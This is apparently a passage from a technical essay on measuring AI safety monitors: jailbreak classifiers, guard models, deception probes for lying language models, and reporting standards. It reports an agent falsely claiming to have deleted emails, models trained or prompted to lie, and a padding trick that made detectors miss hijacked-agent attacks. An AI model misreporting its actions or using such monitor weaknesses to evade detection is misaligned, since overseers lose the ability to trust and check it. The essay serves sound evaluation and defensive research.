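Neither conclusion follows. The reimplementation had a threshold of 0.1% on WildChat, while the original's ceilings allowed up to 5% on single questions. The reimplementation also covered more kinds of weapon, guarded a newer model and handled different traffic. The stricter threshold probably explains most of the gap. The original reported a rise in refusals, while the reimplementation reported a flag rate. That change can't explain the gap, because the original classifiers' flag rate must have been at least as high as the rise in refusals they caused.

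Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes both the 0.38% and the successor's 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, and reports an 87% drop between them. But both figures come from production traffic, which included any harmful requests users sent. Measured against the reimplementation's 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate designs in the same paper had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final design's main improvement was that it needed less computation. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different models at different times.

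The reimplementation's 0.073% is also a small case of threshold drift, since its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Drift can also raise the flag rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, monitors that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations.

When a classifier flags very little, a few real attacks can make up a large part of its flags. If one exchange in 5,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information, and the successor caught every one, those would account for 0.02 percentage points of its 0.05% flag rate. Its false positive rate would then be about 0.03%. Someone would have to read a sample of the flags to find the actual rate. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images has separate sections on offline evaluation and precision in live use.

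A company can also lower its refusal rate without changing how often its classifiers flag requests. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic says on a help page that most blocked requests may get an answer from its next most capable model. The flag rate is more useful for such a system, because counting refusals would miss those flags even though the users didn't get the model they asked for.

### Recall on requests the model would answer

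A chatbot's own refusals can also make a defence look better at catching attacks than it is. If the model refuses a share m of attacks by itself, and the monitor stops a share r of the rest, then

share of attacks blocked = m + (1 − m) × r

The unguarded model in Sharma and colleagues' test blocked 14% of attempts, and jailbreaks still succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. The classifiers therefore stopped (86 − 4.4) ÷ 86, or about 95%, of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The headline figure is fair here because the model blocked so few attempts without help. The same headline could describe a much weaker monitor in front of a model that refuses more:

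| Attacks the model refuses by itself | 14% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rest that a monitor must stop for 95% overall | 94% | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Testing a monitor by itself cannot show how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals, because the usual measure, recall (or catch rate), counts a flagged prompt as a full success even if the model would have refused it anyway.

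*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, published in September 2026, separates the two. It uses 647 harmful requests in three versions, from indirect to blunt, and puts each version to the model Gemma 4 31B eight times. A request counts as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions. These are the results for four guard models on the indirect versions, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts:

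| Guard | All 647 requests flagged | The 307 the model refused | The 340 the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 96% of the requests that the model answered. All four guards did worse on the answered requests than on the refused ones, probably because the guards and the model both react to how openly a request states its purpose, and so tend to miss the same requests.

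The usual recall can be misleading for blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the 647 in this set, but the model refused 635 of them without any help. Llama Guard 3 caught only half of the 12 that the model answered. Twelve requests are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the only ones in the set where a flag would have changed what the user received.

Catching a request that the model would refuse has some value, although the paper argues that it adds nothing. A flag can help a company find an account that keeps asking for dangerous things, and a model that refuses a request eight times may still answer it on the ninth. The usual recall is therefore worth reporting alongside recall on the requests that the model answers.

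Recall on answered requests, like any catch rate, has to be reported with a false positive rate. The study also looks at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The table shows how many of these each guard missed at two thresholds.

| Guard | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 39 |
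| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 272 |

WildGuard improves a lot at the looser threshold but raises ten times as many false alarms. Llama Guard 3 still misses most of the requests.

The rise in refusals on benign traffic likewise leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway. Recall on answered requests and the rise in refusals together measure the attacks stopped and the harmless conversations lost because of the monitor.

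Both figures depend on the guarded model as well as the monitor. When Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma, the number of indirect requests answered rose from 340 to 482. Llama Guard 3's verdicts on the requests were the same for both models, but it caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones with Gemma and only 3.4 times as often with Qwen. A company that updates its chatbot would therefore have to measure both figures again, even if it didn't change the monitor.

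## Reading results for deception probes

Deception probes are meant to catch a model that is lying even when its text reads as honest. They use the same technique as the first stage of Anthropic's jailbreak defence, which is a probe that looks for dangerous content. Published catch rates for deception probes depend heavily on how researchers set the threshold, and it is often unclear which test answers are really lies.

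### From activations to a flag

For every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation, each layer of a language model produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A linear probe scores the token by multiplying one layer's activation, entry by entry, with a vector of weights called a direction, and adding up the products. Researchers find the direction from examples of honest and deceptive text, for instance with logistic regression or by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one.

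To get one score for the response, most researchers then average the token scores, though some take the highest or the last. This choice can matter even when it barely changes the AUROC. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried several options with the same direction on Llama 3.3 70B. Using the highest token score instead of the average raised the share of lies caught from 41% to 55%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.899 to 0.910.

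To set the threshold, researchers usually run the probe on a model's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and choose the score that 1% of those answers exceed. Almost none of the answers should be lies, so they don't need labels. The weakness is that everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe, have little in common with situations in which a model might lie.

### A catch rate that fell from 96% to 73.2%

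In one of the best-known results, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) reported that a linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* and could reproduce that figure only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method.

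The method scores each response by averaging its token scores, then sets the threshold so that 1% of the Alpaca responses exceed it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the Alpaca responses, but still compared response averages with it. When Cooney and colleagues computed the threshold from response averages, the catch rate on the Roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

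For example, suppose the calibration set has 100 honest answers. Of these, 96 are 200 tokens long, and every token in them scores 0.2. The other four are 10 tokens long and have average scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Only 40 of the 19,240 tokens in the pool, about 0.2%, come from the short answers, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0.2.

| Threshold allows 1% of | Threshold | Honest answers flagged | A lie with an average of 0.4 |
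|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | Just above 0.2 | 4 of 100 | Caught |
| Answers | Just above 0.7 | 1 of 100 | Missed |

Pooling gives a long answer 20 times the weight of a short one, so short answers with high scores hardly affect the threshold. The probe detects more lies, but its actual false positive rate is 4%.

Pooling can also make a threshold too strict. If all answers have the same length and scores vary a lot from token to token, the top 1% of tokens may score higher than any answer's average, and the probe will flag nothing. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the pooled threshold was looser in Apollo's case, and unequal lengths are only one possible reason. Counting the flags on a fresh set of honest responses would show whether a threshold is too loose or too strict.

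The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, and a catch rate of 73.2% is still a good result. But anyone who compared a new probe with the original figure was probably using a catch rate measured with more false positives allowed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as using another layer, could shift the catch rate a lot.

### False positives per turn and per session

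The same confusion of units can arise between an agent's turns and its whole session. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressure to mislead the user. A language model then compared each agent's report with the log of what it had done. In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted them all.

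Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims like this one and tested it on 37 sessions that contained such a claim and 295 that didn't. The probe scores each session by its highest-scoring token, and its AUROC was 0.979. They report the catch rate per session, but they set the threshold by the false positive rate per neutral turn and don't give a false positive rate per session in their main results.

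Sessions in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a 1% false positive rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest sessions if errors were independent. Readers can check this estimate against the AUROC, which limits how high the rate per session can be. Every honest session that the probe flags scores higher than every deceptive session that it misses. If the probe catches a fraction T of deceptive sessions and flags a fraction F of honest ones, it ranks at least F × (1 − T) of the honest-deceptive pairs in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of pairs are in the wrong order, so F can be at most 0.021 ÷ (1 − T).

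| False positive rate per neutral turn | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sessions caught | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Honest sessions flagged, if turns were independent | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| Upper limit on honest sessions flagged, from the AUROC | 2.6% | 4.9% | None |

The limits in the bottom row assume that the AUROC compares whole sessions, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. If so, the independence calculation greatly exaggerates the false alarms at the two stricter thresholds, possibly because the false alarms cluster in a few sessions or because the neutral turns came from other data. At the 5% threshold, where the probe catches everything, the AUROC gives no limit, and the probe could be flagging half of the honest sessions. Counting the flagged honest sessions would measure the false alarms directly.

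The catch rates are also rough. Loosening the threshold from 1% to 2% raised the number of sessions caught from 7 to 21, out of only 37. Gemini wrote the reports, but Zhang and colleagues replayed its sessions through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The result shows that a second model's activations can help identify false reports, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether Gemini's own activations reveal an intention to deceive.

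### Thresholds from ordinary answers and from honest ones

Even a threshold that flags exactly 1% of Alpaca answers may flag a very different share of honest answers in a setting where lies occur. Al Zami and colleagues measured both shares on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The model is told to lie in some datasets, has a reason to lie in others, and is fine-tuned to lie in two.

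The table shows their results for four detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over five datasets. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceive. The persona direction is the difference between the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same "I do not know".

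| Detector | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies caught when 1% of honest answers are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Persona direction | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Persona and knowledge combined | 47% | 7% | 38% |

All four detectors have a nominal false positive rate of 1% in the Alpaca columns, but the knowledge direction actually flagged 23% of honest answers. Flagging answers at random at that rate would catch 23% of lies, which accounts for most of the knowledge direction's 34% catch rate. The persona direction catches more lies than the combined detector when both flag 1% of honest answers. The combined detector appears to be the best of the four at the Alpaca threshold, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms there as the persona direction.

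The Alpaca threshold can also be too strict. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The supervised probe ranked these lies well above the honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 because they all scored below the Alpaca threshold. The persona direction could catch more lies on average with fewer false alarms because each dataset got its own threshold, which was lower than Alpaca's where Alpaca's had been too strict.

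A deployed monitor wouldn't have this advantage. It would usually apply one threshold to every response, without information about which kind of situation each came from. Al Zami and colleagues also set these thresholds on the test answers themselves, and one dataset has only 100 honest answers, so a single answer determines the threshold for that dataset. The right-hand column is therefore fair for comparing detectors, but it probably overestimates how much any of them would catch in use.

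Even so, none of the six detectors they compared this way caught half the lies on any model. The best result was 47% on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. Random flagging would have caught 1%.

Bajwa and Poesio found lower rates on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their five deception probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but on two unfamiliar test sets pooled, the five caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. On Roleplaying alone, the set behind Apollo's result, they caught 1.1% to 7.8%.

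Apollo's 1% false positive rate is a share of Alpaca answers, while Bajwa and Poesio count false positives among the honest answers in the test set. Apollo's corrected catch rate of 73.2% on Roleplaying therefore doesn't show that its method is ten times as good. Part of the gap is probably real, though, since Bajwa and Poesio also report a much lower AUROC on Roleplaying (0.706 at best, against 0.964 for Apollo's probe). They think model size is the most likely cause. Cooney and colleagues' finding that all four lie detectors they tried did better on more capable models, across 31 models, offers some support.

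### A detector that finds a phrase

Deception probes can also flag nearly everything in one class of answers. Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction based on characters who pretend not to know things on the dataset of hazardous questions. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 at the Alpaca threshold, far better than the other detectors. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers in which the model said it knew the answer. But it also flagged 95% of the honest answers in which the model said it didn't know.

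Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials of this kind, so the overall false positive rate was just over 6%. A text search that flagged every denial of knowledge would have done slightly better, catching 125 of the 139 lies with a false positive rate of 6.8%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.916.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The main persona directions on Llama had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, but the best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions reached 0.733 or more. The knowledge direction, at 0.793, and the supervised probe, at 0.779, both exceeded that level. Random directions can separate the lies from the honest answers to some extent by topic, because the two groups respond to different questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a bar for a probe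 on a small test set whose lies and honest answers differ in subject.

### When AUROC answers the question

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) defend AUROC as their main score because they want to know whether and where a model's activations contain a signal of deception. They compared layers, kinds of probe and kinds of lie in the training data, and a threshold would add a second source of variation. They accept that a deployed detector needs a strict limit on false positives, and leave that to future work.

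AUROC is a sensible choice for their question. On four Liars' Bench datasets, six probes trained on other data had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48 on Mistral, which is no better than chance. A probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contain something that separates the lies from the honest answers, though it could partly be a difference in topic, and probes trained on the usual data don't find it. That is enough for a researcher to decide whether to look for better training data. A low AUROC is also enough to reject a probe.

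A probe can pick up a signal that separates lies from honest answers and still fail as a monitor. On the hazardous questions, most of the Mistral probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, so they ranked honest answers above lies in more than 80% of pairs. That is as strong evidence of a signal as an AUROC above 0.8, but such a probe is worse than random flagging as a monitor. Only someone with labelled lies from that setting would know to reverse its scores.

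Moustafa and colleagues also report catch rates at a default threshold of 0.5, without false positive rates. When a paper gives a catch rate and an AUROC from the same scores, readers can calculate a minimum false positive rate. Each lie that a probe catches scores higher than each honest answer that it doesn't flag, so the catch rate multiplied by the share of honest answers not flagged can't exceed the AUROC. One of the probes caught 100% of the lies in a dataset where its AUROC was 0.54, so it must have flagged at least 46% of the honest answers. Another caught 76% of the lies in a different dataset with an AUROC of 0.31, so it must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

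### Uncertain labels

All of these rates assume that the test answers labelled as lies are lies and that the others are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The deception they most want to detect is strategic, meaning that a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an apparent example can fall short:

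- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have no aim of misleading Alice, just as an opossum that plays dead has no theory about its predator's beliefs.
- The model may be playing a part. If a prompt casts it as a character with something to hide, it could be following instructions in a story.
- The prompt may have changed what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

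Roleplaying, the test set for Apollo's probe, consists entirely of the second kind of case.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. If some of the supposed lies are sincere, a detector that correctly doesn't flag them will have a lower reported catch rate. If some of the supposedly honest answers are lies, its correct flags count as false positives, which has a large effect at a low budget. Suppose a perfect detector scores every lie above every honest answer, and 30 of the 1,000 answers labelled honest are really lies. A 1% budget allows 10 flags among those 1,000, and all 10 will fall on the mislabelled lies. The threshold must therefore exclude two thirds of the mislabelled lies, and it will exclude about two thirds of the other lies too. The detector's reported catch rate will be about 33%, while its AUROC will be 0.985.

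Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that recognises only that a prompt asks for a dishonest character would have very low error rates on a test made of such prompts, but it might miss a model that lies for its own reasons.

Some of this uncertainty is measurable. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key for a Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The model disputed the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would catch only 66% of the samples labelled as lies, with a 13% false positive rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because the checker makes mistakes and because a response is still a lie if the tested model believes it is false, even when the answer key is wrong.

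The study also examined seven families of models fine-tuned to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier model was meant to secretly believe that its user was a woman. On tasks where the user's gender mattered, such as translating a sentence into French, it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only the lies where the model stated its hidden belief in that reasoning. The table compares detectors on these lies and on lies that models were prompted to tell. The "did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations when the model answers that question about its last message. The third detector is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions.

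| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three probes did much worse on the lies whose labels had better evidence. Apollo's probe and the "did you lie?" probe ranked the trained lies equally well, but Apollo's balanced accuracy was close to chance, so its Alpaca threshold was wrong for these models.

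A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because the test included only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model lied requires a way to detect the lie. A test set with verified labels therefore leaves out the lies that no available method can detect, and catch rates on it are likely to overstate how well a detector would catch the most dangerous cases.

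The labels needed to test a detector depend on the claim it has to support. A claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" requires labels based on verified beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims. Labels based on behaviour are enough for a detector that only has to point auditors towards bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, for example, label a session by whether the agent's report contradicts the log, which a person can check without knowing what the agent believed.

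## Writing a report that exposes a monitor which does not discriminate

A monitor's developers can fit most of what a reader needs into two short tables. The essential numbers are how many harmful and benign cases the test contained and how many of each the monitor flagged. Readers also need to know where the cases came from and how the developers chose the threshold. Many published results on agent monitors, jailbreak defences and deception probes are hard to interpret only because one or two of these details are missing.

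### Seven things to report

Each item in this minimum report exposes some failure, but a poor monitor can still pass any single item. The last column therefore names a failure that the item would miss.

| What to report | Failure it exposes | Failure that survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false positive rate at one frozen threshold | A monitor that flags everything, nothing or at random | A threshold tuned on the test data |
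| Flag rate on recent unlabelled traffic | A threshold that has drifted since the test | Flags that land on the wrong cases at an unchanged rate |
| Source and mix of benign cases, with a false positive rate for each kind | A monitor that reacts to trigger words or to one kind of harmless work | Hand-picked cases within each kind |
| Unit of counting (token, action, turn or session) | A low rate per action that becomes a high rate per session | Near-copies that count as separate cases |
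| Sample sizes and 95% intervals | A rate of zero from a few dozen cases | A large sample of the wrong traffic |
| Precision at several stated base rates | High precision that comes from a test full of attacks | Benign cases that are too easy, which make every precision too high |
| Rows for always-flag, never-flag and random monitors | A score that rewards flagging everything or nothing | A monitor that beats these rows through a quirk of the dataset |

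The report should also name the monitor's model and prompt, say how it counted refusals and unreadable answers, and state the unit the developers used to calculate the threshold. Apollo's deception probe had a published catch rate of 96% instead of 73.2% because of a mismatch of units.

You can fill in the always-flag and never-flag rows from formulas, but the random row is worth simulating because chance can change some scores a lot on a small test. Abbasi and colleagues ran 2,000 random scorers through their test of hijacked agents. At a 2% attack rate, the scorers' weighted average precision had a mean of 0.022, and 95% of them fell between 0.019 and 0.027. AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 scored 0.089 on the same measure, which is low but far above the random scorers' range.

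### Two monitors that catch 95% of attacks

Suppose two companies each announce a monitor for AI agents that catches 95% of attacks. Both ran the same test, and the full report would contain the results below. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, set on separate data before the test | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Unit of counting | Whole session | Whole session |
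| Attacked sessions flagged | 380 of 400: 95% (92% to 97%) | 380 of 400: 95% (92% to 97%) |
| Ordinary benign sessions flagged, from a random sample of one month's traffic | 1,200 of 2,000: 60% (58% to 62%) | 10 of 2,000: 0.5% (0.3% to 0.9%) |
| Hard negatives flagged | 240 of 300: 80% (75% to 84%) | 18 of 300: 6% (4% to 9%) |
| Flag rate on last week's unlabelled traffic | 60% | 0.6% |
| Unreadable answers | None | 3, all counted as flags |

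The other table applies Bayes' rule to the rates for attacked and ordinary sessions. The random monitor flags 60% of sessions, to match Monitor A's false positive rate.

| Monitor | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions at 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% | 600 | 604 | 635 |
| Monitor B | 16% | 66% | 95% | 6 | 14 | 100 |
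| Always flags | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never flags | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 600 | 600 | 600 |

At a 1% base rate, 1,000 sessions contain 10 attacks, and both monitors find 9.5 of them on average. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 100 hours to check Monitor A's alerts and under two and a half hours to check Monitor B's.

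Monitor A catches 95% of attacks, while random flagging with the same false positive rate would catch 60%. Its scores therefore contain some information, and it isn't quite a flag-everything monitor. The report doesn't show whether a higher threshold would make it useful. An ROC curve would show this, as would a small file of raw scores with labels, which would let readers test any threshold.

Monitor B's false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on only 10 flags. As that rate rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, the two ends of its interval, precision at a 0.1% base rate falls from about 26% to 9%, even if the catch rate is exact. If all of a company's benign traffic resembled the hard negatives, precision at a 1% base rate would be 14% instead of 66%.

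An abstract can give both counts in one sentence: "At a threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor flagged 380 of 400 attacked sessions and 10 of 2,000 ordinary ones." If the monitor had flagged 1,200 ordinary sessions instead of 10, the result would impress no reader. Similarly, the 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's prototype are less impressive when reported with its 44% refusal rate.

### What a complete report can still hide

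Monitor B's developers could have filled in every row truthfully and still misled their readers, most easily by tuning the monitor on the test data. If they set the threshold just above the highest of 50 benign test scores, the test would show no false positives, but the expected false positive rate on new cases would be about 2%.

Testing many prompts and reporting only the best one can make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If a team tests 20 prompts on 100 benign cases each, and every prompt has an actual false positive rate of 2%, there is a 94% chance that at least one prompt will produce no false alarms, assuming independent errors. A paper that reports only that prompt will show a false positive rate of 0%.

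*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning on the test data among ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers checked each of 30 papers from leading security conferences, and every paper had at least three of the ten. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether a paper's settings had been tuned on the test data, because the paper didn't describe how they were chosen. Stating how and when the team set the threshold would settle that, if readers trust the statement.

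A team can let readers check that its plan came before the test by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan beforehand. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute once they have the plan, but that can't be used to recover the plan. Abbasi and colleagues registered their plan for AlignmentCheck this way before the first call to the monitor. They predicted that its precision at a 2% attack rate would stay clearly below one half on both benchmarks. For the version on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the upper end of the interval on AgentDojo was 0.591, and they reported that the prediction had failed. The hash stops a team from rewriting its expectations afterwards, but it can't prove that nobody had looked at the test data earlier.

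It is harder to tell when benign cases have been hand-picked, because a list of sources and counts can look respectable. Arp and colleagues built an example for detectors of malicious Android apps by combining 10,000 benign apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones. The malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in one version and from Google's store in the other.

| Results for a detector called Drebin | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google's store |
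|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Catch rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| False positive rate (calculated from the reported precision) | 0.3% | 0.6% |

One of the five features that counted most towards a "benign" verdict was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Both columns would meet a strict limit on false positives, and only someone who asked why the two classes came from different stores would suspect the left-hand column.

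Teams can also pick cases by removing some from the test data. If Monitor B's developers had removed its 10 false alarms as "ambiguous", its false alarm rate would have been zero. Arp and colleagues advise against removing cases with uncertain labels from test data. It is better to use a sampling rule that leaves the team no choice, such as taking every 500th session in March, or to have an outside group choose the benign cases.

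Even an honest test on well-chosen cases gives little evidence of how a monitor will perform against attackers who adapt. Abbasi and colleagues found that their trained detectors relied heavily on the length of the tools' output, which an attacker can change. When they added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attacked session and kept the same thresholds, the main logistic regression's catch rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the recurrent network's from 68.2% to zero. They didn't test whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent. But nothing in the minimum report would have revealed this weakness before someone thought of padding.

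### A scanner that flags almost nothing

A rule that covers only false positives is as easy to satisfy as one that covers only catches. Skills are instruction packages that users install for coding agents. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners for malicious skills on 150 malicious files and 1,500 benign ones. Cisco's SkillScanner grades its findings by severity and can also send files to a language model.

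| Tool and setting | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate, mean of three runs | 115 | 17 | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 27 | 11 | 18.0% | 0.73% |
| SkillScanner, critical findings only | 7 | 9 | 4.7% | 0.60% |
| SkillScanner, any finding | 123 | 1,297 | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
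| Always flags | 150 | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

By false positive rate alone, SkillGate ranks behind a scanner that misses 82% of malicious files, another setting that misses 95%, and a monitor that does nothing. By catch rate alone, it ranks behind a setting that flags benign files more often than malicious ones. Yang and colleagues make the same point when they attribute the 0.73% figure to a detector that rarely fires.

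SkillGate's developers ran the comparison, so it deserves some suspicion. They gave SkillScanner with the language model the threshold that worked best on the test files, but set SkillGate's using separate data, which should favour SkillScanner. The malicious files were hand-made, though, and real ones may be harder to catch. SkillGate's false positives also varied between runs at the same threshold, from 7 (0.5%) to 24 (1.6%). The runs took three weeks, and the company that hosts the language model may have updated it during that time, which could have changed the results.

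LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports both excessive flagging and missed dangers in a small test of 33 dangerous biology tasks and 40 routine ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the dangerous tasks but also flagged 55% of the routine ones. Nemotron flagged only 12% of the routine tasks but caught just 9% of the dangerous ones, so its flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a task was routine.

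A third guard, Shieldstral, outputs a score, and the user sets the threshold. The most accurate threshold flags nothing and gets 40 of the 73 tasks right, the same result a never-flag row would show. Shieldstral's AUROC was 0.41, so it tended to rate routine work as more dangerous than the real threats, and no threshold could fix that. With so few tasks, these rates are rough, and some of the guards weren't built for biology.

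### Existing reporting standards

Since 2003, medicine has had a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests, which sort cases into positive and negative as a monitor does. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) list 30 items for such studies to report in the current version, *STARD 2015*. They warn that a study with only healthy people as controls may misjudge how the test will perform in a clinic. A study of a monitor may likewise misjudge how it will perform in use if the only harmless cases are recipes and small talk.

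In security, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and catch rate when attacks are rare, and computing AUROC only over false positive rates that a team could tolerate. Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for detectors that read agents' records. The table compares all three lists with the minimum report.

| Item | Abbasi and colleagues | STARD 2015 | Arp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
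| Threshold | Fix it without test data | Say whether the team set it in advance | Fix it on separate data |
| Both kinds of error | False positive rate for each kind of benign case | Table of counts | More than a single number |
| Benign cases | State the mix | State what other illnesses the people without the condition had | Discuss how the sample differs from real data |
| Unit of counting | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
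| Uncertainty | Intervals | Intervals, and the reason for the sample size | Not listed |
| Base rate | Precision at stated rates, such as 1% to 10% | Not listed | Discuss false positives in relation to it |
| Baselines | A simple detector that reads only the text | Not listed | Simple models |

None of them lists the unit of counting. In medicine that unit is nearly always the patient, so the question of what to count comes up far less often than with agents.

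Beyond the minimum report, Abbasi and colleagues ask for the catch rate for each attack pattern and the share of test tool calls that involve tools from the detector's training data. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, they want to know whether the same method can succeed after training on that benchmark. If it can't, the features may be too weak whatever the training data. They recommend changing cues that attackers control, as they did with the padding. They also want ready-made monitors tested the same way as trained ones, using the decision rule that comes with the software. These requests are sensible for a research paper, though probably too many for a product announcement.

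Unlike the other two, STARD includes an item on whether the cases formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, which is the item most likely to reveal hand-picked benign cases. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for medical tests that use AI, covering datasets, how a study evaluated the AI, and fairness. A monitor's developers would have to adapt it because it is a standard for diagnosis.

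### Whether STARD improved reporting

The checklist probably improved reporting a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations of its 25-item 2003 version that found an average gain of 1.4 items per study (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). They call the state of reporting "far from optimal".

Two later studies scored papers from 2015 and 2019 in radiology journals on 29 of the current STARD items. *European Radiology* began to encourage authors to follow STARD in 2017, and its mean score rose from 15.1 to 16.3 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy …*). The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016, and its median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023, *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use …*).

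The average combines items with very different results. In *Radiology*, three years after the checklist became compulsory, the share of papers with a diagram of how patients moved through the study had risen from 38% to 96%. The share with a cross-tabulation, the table of how many sick and healthy people tested positive and negative, had risen only from 5% to 11%, or 3 papers out of 27. Readers most need those four counts to spot a test that flags everyone.

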